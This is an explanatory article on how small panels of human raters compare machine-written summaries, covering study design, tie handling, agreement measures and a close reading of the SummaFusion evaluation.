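# Human preference studies for abstractive summaries: how small panels of raters compare two summaries and give reasons

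## What a summary preference study is

In a summary preference study, people read two or more summaries of the same document and say which one they prefer. Researchers in natural language processing run these studies mostly to find out whether a new summarization system does better than an older one. The people who judge are called raters, and together they form the study's panel, which tends to be small. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people had judged machine-written text. Among the papers that gave a number of raters, the median was three. Of all 284 papers, 22% had raters compare texts in pairs.

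### One news item, two summaries

The document that a summary condenses is its source. Research datasets usually pair each source with a reference summary, most often the work of a person, which serves as the model answer. An extractive summary consists of sentences or phrases copied from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content in new words. Here is an invented source of three sentences:

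> Harfield council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane bridge for repairs. The bridge will shut on 3 March and reopen in September. Inspectors found cracks in two of its supports last month.

Suppose the reference summary is "Mill Lane bridge will close from March to September because inspectors found cracked supports." Two systems produce these rivals:

> Summary A: Mill Lane bridge will close from March to December after inspectors found cracks in two supports.
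>
> Summary B: Harfield council will close a bridge for repairs.

Informativeness is how much of the source's important content a summary conveys. Summary A is much more informative, since a reader learns which bridge will close, when and why. Summary B leaves out everything a driver in Harfield would want to know.

A summary is factually consistent, which some researchers call faithful, if the source supports everything in it. Summary B is better on this criterion because, according to the source, the bridge reopens in September, not December. Raters judge consistency only against the source, so Summary A would still be inconsistent if the newspaper had made a mistake and the bridge really stayed shut until December.

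Fluency is how grammatical and readable the summary is, and a rater can judge it without looking at the source. The two summaries are about equally fluent. But if system B had repeated a phrase, as in "will close a bridge a bridge for repairs", Summary A would win on fluency and informativeness while Summary B would still win on consistency. A rater who has to name the better summary overall must then weigh Summary A's wrong month against Summary B's missing bridge name. Two careful raters can reach different decisions without either having misread anything.

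Real summaries split in the same way. For Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, three experts scored system summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 on several qualities. One article was about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. A fairly smooth summary of it contained the claim that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", and the experts gave it 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. Another summary had the facts right but ended a sentence with "camera camera camera", and it got 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. (Fabbri and colleagues also scored coherence, how well the sentences hang together, apart from fluency. Their nearest equivalent to informativeness was relevance, which also counts against a summary any excess detail.)

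Consistency errors can be much worse than a wrong month. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, checked 200 summaries from abstractive systems of the time and found factual problems in 60 of them. In one case the source was about a teacher who tackled a gunman at his school, but the summary had the teacher opening fire.

### Why researchers ask people

A reference summary is only one acceptable answer among many. Kryściński and colleagues asked workers to summarize news articles and mark the sentences on which they based their summaries. The articles averaged nearly 17 sentences. Workers marked about 5.4 different sentences per article, but three or more workers agreed on only 0.6. When the summaries had to answer three set questions, three or more workers agreed on 1.4 sentences. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how open-ended the task was.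 Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022) likewise write in *Towards Summary Candidates Fusion* that many outputs can be satisfying for a task this subjective.

How good a summary is also depends on who reads it. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper on vaccine development. A biomedical researcher may want the methods and statistics, while a family doctor wants guidance for patients, so no single reference summary can serve as the model answer for both.

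Automatic scores depend heavily on such references. The most common, ROUGE, counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with the reference. Summary A contains eleven of the fourteen words in the reference about the bridge, and Summary B contains three. Correcting December to September in Summary A would add only one matching word, so the score hardly reflects the mistake that would most mislead a driver. ROUGE would also give a low score to an accurate summary that used different words.

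Researchers also use model judges, which are language models that rate or compare summaries in place of people. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share with model judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking the model judge against human judgments. Researchers still need some human ratings to tell whether a model judge is a good substitute for human raters.

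### The parts of a study

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) is a form on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation. It defines a single experiment as the evaluation of one set of directly comparable systems under one experimental design, even if the raters judge several qualities. A preference study that is a single experiment in this sense has six steps.

1. The researchers sample source documents. They choose the dataset, the number of documents and the way of drawing them, which is best done at random. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarization systems from 2017 to 2019, and found that 41 used between 20 and 34 documents and 21 used between 50 and 99. The dataset also shapes what a study can show. Ravaut and colleagues left out the popular CNN/DailyMail news collection because its summaries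 copy so much from the articles.

2. They produce the summaries. Usually one system is new and the other is an established baseline, and some researchers enter the reference summary as a further competitor (25 of the 95 evaluations did). Length needs watching. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had model judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs that had a winner. Once the researchers had held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, that fell to 57%. Their judges were language models, but they also cite earlier findings that people favour longer summaries.

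3. They hide which system wrote which summary, and shuffle the order. The raters in *LLM-ReSum* (2026) saw the source with a "Summary A" and a "Summary B" in random order and did not know how either had come about. Fabbri and colleagues drew a fresh order for each rater. If the new system always came first, a habit of picking the first summary would look like a preference for the new system. Zarei and colleagues showed their model judges each pair in both orders, and with no option to call the two equal, the judges chose the same position twice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the page layout. Those figures do not carry over to people. Shuffling is cheap, though, and it spreads any such habit evenly over the systems.

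4. They put the question to the raters. The wording can decide the winner. In *SummaReranker* (2022), three graduate students compared summaries of 50 documents per dataset and said which was more faithful, with a tie allowed. Wang, Lin and Kao (2026), in *SCURank*, hired three raters online for 30 articles from each of two datasets. They asked for an overall preference, again with a tie allowed, and for scores from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, conciseness and completeness. A rater of the two bridge summaries would have to choose Summary B under the first wording and might well choose Summary A under the second. It also matters whether raters see the source. Steen and Markert could leave it out because they asked only about coherence and repetition, but without it no rater could know that December is wrong.

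5. They aggregate the answers. Suppose three raters judge three documents. On one document all three prefer system A, and on each of the others two of the three prefer system B. A count of every vote gives system A the win by five to four. A count of one majority verdict per document gives it to system B by two to one. Only about 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read contained any rule for settling disagreements, with majority vote the most common.

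6. They test the result, to see whether chance alone could have produced the margin. Wang and colleagues applied a paired t-test, a standard test for matched scores, to their ratings. Many researchers skip this step. In Steen and Markert's survey, 47 of the 95 evaluations had no statistical analysis, and none of the 284 papers in the later survey used a power analysis, a calculation made beforehand of how many judgments a study needs in order to detect a difference of a given size.

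Researchers can settle nearly all of this before rating begins. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) takes twenty questions from Shimorina and Belz's form for that purpose, including how the researchers select the outputs, what the raters see, and what training the raters get. Published reports usually leave out a lot. Mei and colleagues drew up their own list of twenty things a paper should report and gave credit for any mention, but the median paper covered seven. Nearly a quarter of the papers did not give the number of raters, so readers cannot tell whether a win reflects the preferences of three people or thirty.

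### Single summaries and whole systems

A preference study yields results at two levels. An item-level result concerns one summary or one pair, such as "two of three raters preferred Summary A of the bridge story". A system-level result is an average over many documents, such as the share of all comparisons that system A won. Researchers who build systems mostly care about system-level results, which can be much more stable than the individual judgments they average.

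Steen and Markert measured rater agreement with 60 raters and 100 news articles, each with summaries from four systems and a reference. The raters agreed only weakly on single summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored between 0.18 and 0.43, depending on the quality judged and the form of the question. Steen and Markert then repeatedly split the judgments into two halves that shared no raters or documents, and compared each system's average score across the halves. These averages correlated at between 0.91 and 0.98, so much of the apparent noise in single judgments averages out over many documents and raters.

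With three raters and fifty documents, the quirks of individual articles largely even out, but the raters' own preferences do not. If one rater always favours short summaries, that preference determines a third of the votes on every document, however many documents are added. A small panel's system-level result may therefore be a precise measurement of what those three people like, but a much rougher one of what readers in general would like.

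### Comparing systems and training them

Researchers also collect preferences to train models. The systems Fabbri and colleagues evaluate include two early examples from 2019. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four summaries and used the answers to adjust GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Böhm and colleagues used 2,500 human judgments to train a reward function, a model that predicts how people would score a text and so can guide the training of a summarizer.

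Collecting preferences to train a model involves much the same task for raters, who read two texts and pick one. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), which covers long research reports rather than summaries, 16 raters compared pairs of anonymous reports, chose one from each pair, and wrote one to three sentences on their main reason. The result is a dataset of questions, each with a preferred and a rejected report. Researchers collecting such data don't need to decide which of two systems is better, so they don't need to test whether the difference between them is significant. They judge success by whether the trained model improves, and finding that out usually requires a comparison.

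The two purposes also lead to different designs, most visibly in the handling of ties. The raters of the research reports had no tie option, presumably because a model learns little from a pair without a winner. In a comparison of systems, ties are part of the result. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, Wang and colleagues' system won 40% of the comparisons, lost 20% and tied the other 40%. If the raters had been forced to choose, readers would not have learned how often the two systems were too close to tell apart.

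## A three-rater study from start to finish

Ravaut and colleagues tested SummaFusion, a summarization system from 2022, with human readers in a study small enough to follow from the choice of documents to the final counts. For each document, an older model called PEGASUS first writes fifteen candidate summaries. SummaFusion then reads the document and all the candidates and writes a new summary, which may use words that no candidate contains. Much stronger systems have since replaced both models, but researchers still use the design, as Wang and colleagues did in 2026.

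### Fifty documents and two rivals

Ravaut and colleagues drew 50 documents at random from each of three datasets: XSum (BBC news articles), Reddit TIFU (long posts in which people recount their own mishaps) and SAMSum (short written conversations). XSum articles average about 415 words, Reddit posts about 386 and SAMSum conversations 124. The reference summaries in all three datasets average 21 to 23 words, so the raters were comparing very short texts.

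Raters compared SummaFusion's summary of each document separately with two others. One was from PEGASUS, the model that supplies the candidates, so a preference for SummaFusion would mean that the extra step improves on PEGASUS alone. The other was from SummaReranker, an earlier system by the same group that picks one of the PEGASUS candidates and leaves it unchanged. A preference for SummaFusion here would mean that writing a new summary works better than choosing well among the candidates.

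Three volunteers judged each dataset, all of them graduate students with professional English. Each rater judged fifty documents per dataset against each of two rivals, which makes 900 judgments across the three datasets. Ravaut and colleagues do not say whether anyone volunteered for more than one dataset, so there were between three and nine raters in total. If the same three students judged everything, the results do not come from three separate panels.

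One of the XSum articles in the paper's appendix gives a feel for the task, though it may not have been among the fifty. It is about the ferry between Hythe and Southampton, the pier train that serves it, and a presenter, Mr Snow, who supports a community group's plan to take over the pier and train. His first name does not appear in the article. PEGASUS's top candidate correctly has him backing a campaign, but it puts the ferry on the Isle of Wight and makes him Jon Snow of BBC Radio Solent. In SummaFusion's version he is Jonathan Snow of the same station, he launches the campaign himself, and the ferry service has become the world's oldest pier train. (He was in fact the television historian Dan Snow.)

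A rater could prefer either summary or call it a tie, and here all three answers would be defensible. Someone who knows the south coast might object most to the Isle of Wight error, someone else might object more to the claim that Snow started the campaign, and a third person might find the summaries equally bad because both invent a presenter. Raters who chose a tie did not have to give a reason. Those with a preference had to select at least one of three: the preferred summary was more informative, more fluent or grammatical, or more factually consistent with the source. Informativeness was the most common reason for choosing SummaFusion in all six comparisons.

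### The counts

Each cell below shows the average number of documents, out of fifty, for which a rater gave that answer. The standard deviation, in brackets, measures how much the three raters' counts varied.

| Dataset | Rival | Rival preferred | SummaFusion preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | PEGASUS | 15.33 (6.11) | 24.33 (7.57) | 10.33 (8.08) |
| XSum | SummaReranker | 20.33 (3.21) | 20.33 (0.58) | 9.33 (3.06) |
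| Reddit TIFU | PEGASUS | 9.67 (1.53) | 30.67 (3.79) | 9.67 (4.93) |
| Reddit TIFU | SummaReranker | 12.67 (1.53) | 32.33 (1.53) | 5.00 (1.00) |
| SAMSum | PEGASUS | 14.67 (1.53) | 26.00 (4.36) | 9.33 (2.89) |
| SAMSum | SummaReranker | 17.00 (1.00) | 24.33 (1.53) | 8.67 (2.08) |

On XSum, the average rater preferred PEGASUS for 15.33 articles and SummaFusion for 24.33, and called 10.33 a tie. The three raters together therefore gave PEGASUS 46 votes and SummaFusion 73, with 31 ties, for a total of 150 judgments. SummaFusion also beat PEGASUS by 92 votes to 29 on Reddit TIFU and by 78 to 44 on SAMSum. Against SummaReranker, it won by 97 to 38 on Reddit TIFU and by 73 to 51 on SAMSum, and drew 61 to 61 on XSum. Over all 900 judgments, SummaFusion received 474 votes and its rivals 269, with 157 ties.

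The win rate from these votes depends on whether ties are counted. On Reddit TIFU, SummaFusion won 61% of all judgments against PEGASUS and 65% against SummaReranker, which makes SummaReranker look easier to beat. Excluding ties reverses the order, to 76% against PEGASUS and 72% against SummaReranker, because the raters called 29 ties in the PEGASUS comparison and only 15 in the other.

Ravaut and colleagues conclude that people "clearly prefer" SummaFusion to PEGASUS on every dataset. The Reddit TIFU results support this well, since the two systems' averages are 21 documents apart and the standard deviations are below 4. The XSum results support it less well. The averages are 9 documents apart, but the standard deviations are 6.11 and 7.57, so the raters differed from one another by nearly as much as the systems did. The raters also varied widely in how often they chose a tie, with a standard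 deviation of 8.08 around an average of 10.33.

The paper's conclusion that the raters found SummaFusion and SummaReranker equal in quality on XSum is also open to question. The two systems tied over the fifty articles, but the raters usually thought one summary was better than the other. They expressed a preference in 122 of the 150 judgments, choosing SummaFusion's summary in exactly half of those.

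### The group's earlier study

The same group had run a simpler study a few months earlier for *SummaReranker*. The raters were three graduate students who had scored above 100 out of 120 on the TOEFL, a test of English. For each of 50 documents per dataset, they saw the source, PEGASUS's top summary and the candidate that SummaReranker had picked. They judged only which summary was more faithful to the source, and could choose a tie.

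On CNN/DailyMail, the news collection that the group later dropped, the raters chose SummaReranker's pick in 49% of judgments and PEGASUS's summary in 32%. On Reddit TIFU, they chose SummaReranker's pick in 58%. On XSum, they chose SummaReranker's pick in 30% (45 votes) and PEGASUS's summary in 28% (42 votes), and rated the other 42% as ties.

There were so many ties partly because both summaries came from the same fifteen or so candidates, which could be nearly identical. For one XSum article about policewomen in Turkey and headscarves, PEGASUS's top candidate began "The Turkish authorities have lifted a ban" and SummaReranker's choice began "Turkey has lifted a ban". The rest was word for word the same, so no rater could call one more faithful than the other.

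The question itself also produced ties, which could hide a real improvement. The paper illustrates SummaReranker with two summaries of an article about roadside litter. SummaReranker's choice includes a sentence, missing from the PEGASUS summary, in which the head of a countryside charity accuses officials of ruining the countryside. The article supports everything in both summaries, so a careful rater would have to call them equally faithful, even though only one covers this important point.

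In the SummaFusion study, raters who cared about the missing sentence could prefer the summary that had it and give "more informative" as the reason. The new design also compared SummaFusion with the group's own previous system as well as with PEGASUS, and only the comparison with the previous system showed the draw on XSum. Ties against PEGASUS on XSum fell from 42% to 21%. The group broadened the question at the same time as it introduced SummaFusion, which writes new sentences, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop.

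The broader question, however, did not require raters to judge faithfulness for every pair, as the earlier study had. A rater who preferred a summary because it was more informative did not have to say which of the two was more consistent with the source. The raters' answers therefore do not show how often SummaFusion's summaries were more faithful.

### What the paper leaves out

The SummaFusion paper describes its human study in two paragraphs and a table. The appendices contain automatic scores, training settings and more example summaries, but nothing else about the raters. Ravaut and colleagues released their code and trained models but not the ratings, so outsiders cannot use the raw data to fill in the missing details.

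Ravaut and colleagues give no agreement coefficient, such as Krippendorff's alpha, to place their raters between chance and perfect agreement. The standard deviations cannot replace it, because they compare only the raters' totals. Suppose that each of three raters preferred SummaFusion on 20 documents, preferred the rival on 20 and called 10 a tie. Every standard deviation would be zero whether the raters gave the same answer on every document or agreed no more often than if each had assigned those fifty answers at random. The XSum draw could therefore mean that the two systems are good at different articles, or that the three raters' choices have little in common. Low agreement would not make the totals worthless, as Steen and Markert's stable system averages show.

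The individual raters' counts are missing too. An average of 24 with a standard deviation of about 7 could come from raters who chose SummaFusion 17, 24 and 31 times, or from raters who chose it 20, 20 and 32 times. In the second case one enthusiast is responsible for most of the system's lead. With only three raters it would have taken one more line per comparison to print the counts, and readers could then have seen whether any rater preferred PEGASUS on XSum. (Because the counts are whole numbers that add up to fifty, it is possible to recover a good deal of this from the averages and standard deviations.)

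The group also did not run a significance test on votes such as the 73 to 46 against PEGASUS on XSum. In *SummaReranker*, the same researchers had used t-tests on their gains in automatic scores but not on their raters' choices. The automatic scores covered the full test sets, which is 11,334 articles for XSum. The human results needed testing more, because chance has a much larger effect with only fifty articles.

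The instructions to the raters do not appear in the paper either, so "tie" could have meant that the summaries were equally good or that the rater could not decide. A rater who took it in the second sense would probably use it more often. Ravaut and colleagues do not say whether they hid the names of the systems, shuffled the order of the summaries or showed the source, or how they found their volunteers. If the volunteers were students from the same laboratory, they might have recognised a SummaFusion summary or known which result their colleagues were hoping for.

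Ravaut and colleagues also do not say, in their account of the human study, which versions of the rival systems the raters saw. Their comparison by automatic scores included two versions each of PEGASUS and SummaReranker, which differ in how PEGASUS searches for its candidates. For both rivals, the version that used ordinary beam search, which keeps only the most probable wordings at each step, had the higher ROUGE-1 score on all three datasets. SummaFusion itself worked from candidates that the other search method had produced, so the raters may well have compared it with the lower-scoring version of each rival. If so, its wins would be somewhat less impressive.

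## How the question is put: pairs, rankings, scales and ties

Ravaut and colleagues asked raters to pick the better of two summaries or call a tie. Other researchers ask raters to rank all the summaries, pick the best and worst of a set, or score each one on a scale. The question format affects how well raters agree, and how researchers count ties affects how large a system's lead looks.

### Four formats

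A pairwise comparison gives each system a win rate, the share of comparisons that it wins. The format works well for comparing a new system with one baseline, but it requires many more judgments as systems are added, since five summaries of one article make ten pairs. Raters can also compare single sentences. Zopf (2018), in *Estimating Summary Quality with Pairwise Preferences*, collected such preferences, which cost less than reference summaries.

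In a full ranking, the rater puts all the summaries of a source in order from best to worst. One ranking of five summaries gives the rater's preference in all ten pairs. A system's score is its average rank, where 1 is the best possible.

In best-worst scaling, the rater sees a set of summaries, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is the best and D the worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown, so two choices settle five of the six pairs. *Evaluation of Abstractive Summarisation Models with Machine Translation in Deliberative Processes* (2021) used this format to compare six systems on summaries of debates. The six summaries of each debate were arranged in nine sets of four, so that each summary appeared in six sets. A summary's score was the percentage of its sets in which it was picked as best minus the percentage in which it was picked as worst.

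With a Likert scale, the rater gives each summary its own number, typically from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and the system's score is the average. The points on a true Likert scale run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but summarization researchers use the name for most numbered scales. Likert scales have long been the most common format. Of the 95 evaluations in Steen and Markert's survey, 43 used Likert scales, 14 used pairs, 9 used full rankings and 9 used best-worst scaling. *CADS* (2024), a review of research on summarizing conversations, also describes Likert scales as the main method.

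Of the four formats, only the Likert scale shows whether a summary is any good. A rater who prefers SummaFusion's account of the Hythe ferry to PEGASUS's may think both are poor, and a pairwise vote does not record that.

The weakness of scales is that people use them differently. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, point out that some raters favour one part of a scale, such as the middle, and that others want to put an item between two points. In their study of the sentiment of words and phrases, best-worst scaling with three judgments per item was as reliable as a rating scale with ten.

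Raters can use the same scale very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts scored Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. A rater's scores can also change over time. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021), 43 workers repeated their judgments after a week, and on a five-point scale the same worker's score changed by 0.92 on average.

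A harsh rater barely affects a comparison if the same person scores both systems, because the harshness lowers both averages. A bigger problem arises when nearly every summary scores close to full marks, which leaves little room for a better system to score higher. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) asked for factuality scores from 1 to 5, and its four systems averaged between 4.74 and 4.87.

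### When forcing an order helps

Steen and Markert tested whether raters agree more when they rank summaries or when they score them. In each task, raters judged either coherence or repetition, and they either scored each summary on a seven-point scale or ranked an article's five summaries without ties. The experiment used 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with five summaries, divided into 20 blocks of five articles. Three raters judged all 25 summaries in a block. Nobody could judge more than one block, so each task needed 60 raters, who made 1,500 judgments in total. The raters were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a site for paid studies.

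Raters agreed much more on coherence when they ranked summaries (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43) than when they used a Likert scale (0.22). On repetition, they agreed more with the scale (0.27) than with rankings (0.18).

Steen and Markert suspect that the ban on ties explains the reversal. Most of the repetition scores were 7, the top of the scale, meaning no repetition. Suppose that two raters both find all five summaries of an article free of repetition. On a scale, they would both give five 7s and agree completely. If they had to rank the summaries, each would have to choose an arbitrary order, and two arbitrary orders agree on only five of the ten pairs on average. Some raters complained that the summaries were hard to rank because they mostly avoided repetition.

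Tang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge the factual consistency of four systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and 100 XSum articles. On CNN/DailyMail, forced choice did far better than the five-point scale, even though many of the scale scores were 4 or 5, which by Steen and Markert's reasoning should have made forced choice do badly.

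| Study | Quality judged | Dataset | Alpha, ordering the summaries | Alpha, Likert scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steen and Markert | Coherence | CNN/DailyMail | 0.43 (full ranking) | 0.22 |
| Steen and Markert | Repetition | CNN/DailyMail | 0.18 (full ranking) | 0.27 |
| Tang and colleagues | Factual consistency | CNN/DailyMail | 0.16 (best-worst) | 0.04 |
| Tang and colleagues | Factual consistency | XSum | 0.25 (best-worst) | 0.22 |

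Best-worst scaling also gave more consistent system scores than the rating scale. When Tang and colleagues split the CNN/DailyMail judgments in half, the systems' scores from the two halves correlated at 0.88 with best-worst scaling and 0.46 with the rating scale. They suggest that workers using best-worst scaling had to choose between two summaries of similar quality, while workers using the rating scale could give both a 5.

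Both results make sense if a forced choice helps when summaries differ slightly and hurts when they do not differ at all. Two summaries can easily both be free of repetition, but two that both look accurate may still differ in a date or a name that a rater notices only on a closer look. Best-worst scaling also forces fewer choices than a full ranking, because it leaves the middle two summaries unordered. But the two teams studied different qualities and used different ordering tasks, so this is only a plausible reading.

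Letting raters say how big a difference was also helped. Tang and colleagues tried a version of best-worst scaling in which workers graded the gap between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale. Alpha rose from 0.16 to 0.29 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.25 to 0.31 on XSum.

Machine translation offers a cleaner test of whether it helps to see two texts together. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged the same passages in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or only said whether one of two translations was better, much better, or about the same as the other. The same three translators judged a given passage in all three settings.

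For English to German, alpha was 0.23 for one translation at a time, 0.36 for marking errors side by side and 0.24 for simply choosing. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24. Simply choosing therefore brought almost no gain in agreement, though Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. They think that choosing is hard because a translator has to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once, without writing anything down. (The one-at-a-time judgments dated from 2023 and the others from 2024, so some of the differences may come from the gap in time.)

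### What a tie option is for

A tie option protects a study from arbitrary choices. The two summaries about Turkish policewomen in the earlier SummaReranker study differed only in their first few words, so a rater with no tie option would have had to pick one at random. Random picks pull a win rate towards 50% and add noise, and readers cannot tell them apart from real preferences in the results.

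In a study by Song and colleagues, translators rated two competing translations as equal more often when they compared them directly. The translations tied about 7% of the time when translators marked errors in one text at a time, 12% to 17% when they marked errors side by side, and 16% to 19% when they simply chose between the two. One reason is that a translator working on one text at a time may mark an error in it and miss the identical error in the other. In Chinese to English, translators marked shared errors consistently 27% of the time when working on one text at a time, compared with 67% side by side. Some of the differences between separately scored texts are therefore probably lapses of attention.

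But raters can call a tie to avoid effort, since it is quicker than hunting for a wrong date in two similar summaries. Ties were quicker still in the SummaFusion study, because only raters with a preference had to give a reason. The published averages and standard deviations for the study's XSum comparison with PEGASUS fit only one set of whole numbers, in which the three raters called 3, 9 and 19 ties. The rater with 19 may have had a stricter idea of what counts as a real difference, or may have been less willing to look for one, and the totals don't show which.

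Frequent ties can also hide a small but real difference. For one pair of English-German systems in Song and colleagues' study, translators who chose between translations without marking errors called 37% of their comparisons ties. One system led slightly, by a margin well within what chance could produce. In both settings where translators marked errors, the other system led by a statistically significant margin.

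Researchers can make ties easier to interpret by telling raters when to choose them, for example whether to call a tie when each summary is better in a different way. They can also offer a "slightly better" option for raters who lean one way, though that brings back some arbitrary choices. Zhao and colleagues reduced the incentive to rush by locking the answer until a rater had looked at a pair for ten seconds.

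### Three ways to count ties

When raters can call ties, researchers usually calculate a win rate in one of three ways. They can divide a system's wins by all comparisons, so that a tie counts as a win for neither system. They can count each tie as half a win for each system. Or they can drop the ties and divide by the remaining comparisons.

Against PEGASUS on XSum, SummaFusion had 73 wins, 46 losses and 31 ties. Its win rate is 48.7% (73/150) of all comparisons, 59.0% (88.5/150) if each tie counts as half a win, and 61.3% (73/119) if ties are dropped. A reader who saw only the first figure might think that SummaFusion had lost, but PEGASUS won only 30.7% of all comparisons.

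| SummaFusion against | All comparisons | Ties split | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, XSum | 48.7% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| PEGASUS, Reddit TIFU | 61.3% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| SummaReranker, Reddit TIFU | 64.7% | 69.7% | 71.9% |

On Reddit TIFU, the first and third methods disagree about which rival was weaker. Splitting the ties puts the two rivals almost level, which is probably the fairest way to describe two results as similar as 92 to 29 and 97 to 38.

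Dropping ties always makes the leading system look better than splitting them does, and the effect grows with the number of ties. Suppose a system wins three comparisons, loses one and ties 46. Its win rate is 75% with ties dropped, 52% with ties split and 6% as a share of all comparisons. The 75% accurately describes the four comparisons in which someone had a preference, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how much better the system is. An advantage of splitting ties is that the result depends only on the margin. SummaFusion's lead of 27 votes is 18% of 150, and adding half of that to 50% gives 59%.

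The first method works well if a study also reports the rival's win rate and the tie rate, because readers can then calculate the other two figures. A win rate reported without its tie rule is nearly useless for comparing studies.

### Tie rules in 2026

Recent studies handle ties in different ways. Wang and colleagues had three raters judge each pair, and a summary needed at least two votes to win. If each summary got one vote and the third rater called a tie, the pair counted as a tie.

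This rule can produce more ties than the raters called. Suppose three raters answer at random, choosing A, B or a tie equally often. Of the 27 possible combinations of answers, seven give A at least two votes and seven give B at least two. The other 13, or 48%, have no winner, although each rater calls a tie only a third of the time. Wang and colleagues reported ties on 12 of the 30 XSum articles (40%) and attributed them to XSum's short summaries being harder to tell apart. That may be right, but some of the 12 could be articles on which one rater preferred A and another preferred B. Publishing the individual votes would separate the two cases.

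Soetedjo and colleagues instead used a ranking to test Minimum Bayes Risk decoding, which picks, from many summaries a model has written, the one that agrees best with the rest. Three raters on Mechanical Turk ranked five summaries of each of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, and could give two or more summaries the same rank. Allowing ties means raters don't have to make up an order, which was probably a problem for Steen and Markert's raters. But ties complicate the average rank, because a rater who gives ranks of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 moves the averages much less than one who uses all five ranks. Raters who see few differences therefore have less influence on which system wins.

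For each article, Soetedjo and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well each pair of the three raters agreed. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. They kept only the highest of the three values for each article and averaged these across articles, which gave 0.703. Three raters ranking at random would score above 0.3 by this method, so 0.703 indicates less agreement than it seems to.

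In a study outside summarization, Zhao and colleagues let fifteen painting experts choose A, B or a tie. One expert never called a tie, and another called one in 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who called more ties tended to agree less with their panel's overall ranking. Zhao and colleagues conclude that too many ties hide real differences in quality. Alternatively, experts who were less sure may have both called more ties and ranked the paintings less well, in which case banning ties would not have made them more accurate.

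How the researchers scored ties mattered much less. They turned the experts' 45,900 pairwise judgments into scores in two ways, one that counted a tie as half a win and one that modelled ties as a separate outcome. Both methods used the same few paintings with agreed ratings to fix the scale, and the resulting rankings were almost identical. The choice of method matters more when a panel of three judges fifty documents, because there are far fewer votes to average.

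### What raters see on the screen

Shuffling the two summaries keeps a rater's bias toward the left-hand one from always helping the same system. But if researchers toss a coin for each of fifty documents, the new system could appear on the left 18 or 32 times. It is better to put it on the left for exactly 25 documents, chosen at random. Rankings are harder to balance because five summaries can be ordered in 120 ways, but researchers can still put each system in each position ten times.

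The order in which summaries appear strongly affects how some model judges rank them. Wang and colleagues tested GPTRank, a method in which a language model ranks several summaries of an article, by running it five times on 1,000 articles. The rankings from different runs had a Kendall's tau of about 0.77 when the summaries stayed in the same order and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled them. Human raters may be much less sensitive to order, but researchers can check this only if they record the order in which each rater saw the summaries.

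The position of the source also matters. In the Harfield example, a rater who has just read that the bridge will reopen in September will probably notice at once that Summary A gives December, but may not notice that Summary B fails to name the bridge, because the name is still fresh in mind. A rater who reads the summaries first, like an ordinary reader, will wonder which bridge Summary B means, but may accept December and not check it carefully later. Reading the source first should therefore help raters judge consistency, and reading it last should help them judge how well a summary works on its own. If the source and both summaries are on one screen, each rater chooses an order, and two raters may differ partly because they read in different orders.

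*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) compared two screens for judging summaries. Its six raters were in-house staff at Google who had judged summaries for at least six months. On the familiar screen, they picked the best of five summaries of a web article. On the new one, they picked as many good summaries as they liked and ranked them. The new screen was also easier to read, and clicking a word highlighted it everywhere it appeared in the article and the summaries. The raters judged 500 articles on each screen, with three raters per article.

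Gooding and colleagues expected raters to agree more on the new screen, but they agreed less. When raters chose the best summary, the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters was 0.59 on the familiar screen and 0.46 on the new one. Kappa uses the same scale as alpha.

All six raters said the highlighter was useful. The logs showed that one had never used it, while another had highlighted 509 words. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people praise a new tool when their employer asks about it, so researchers should check how raters use a tool as well as what they say about it.

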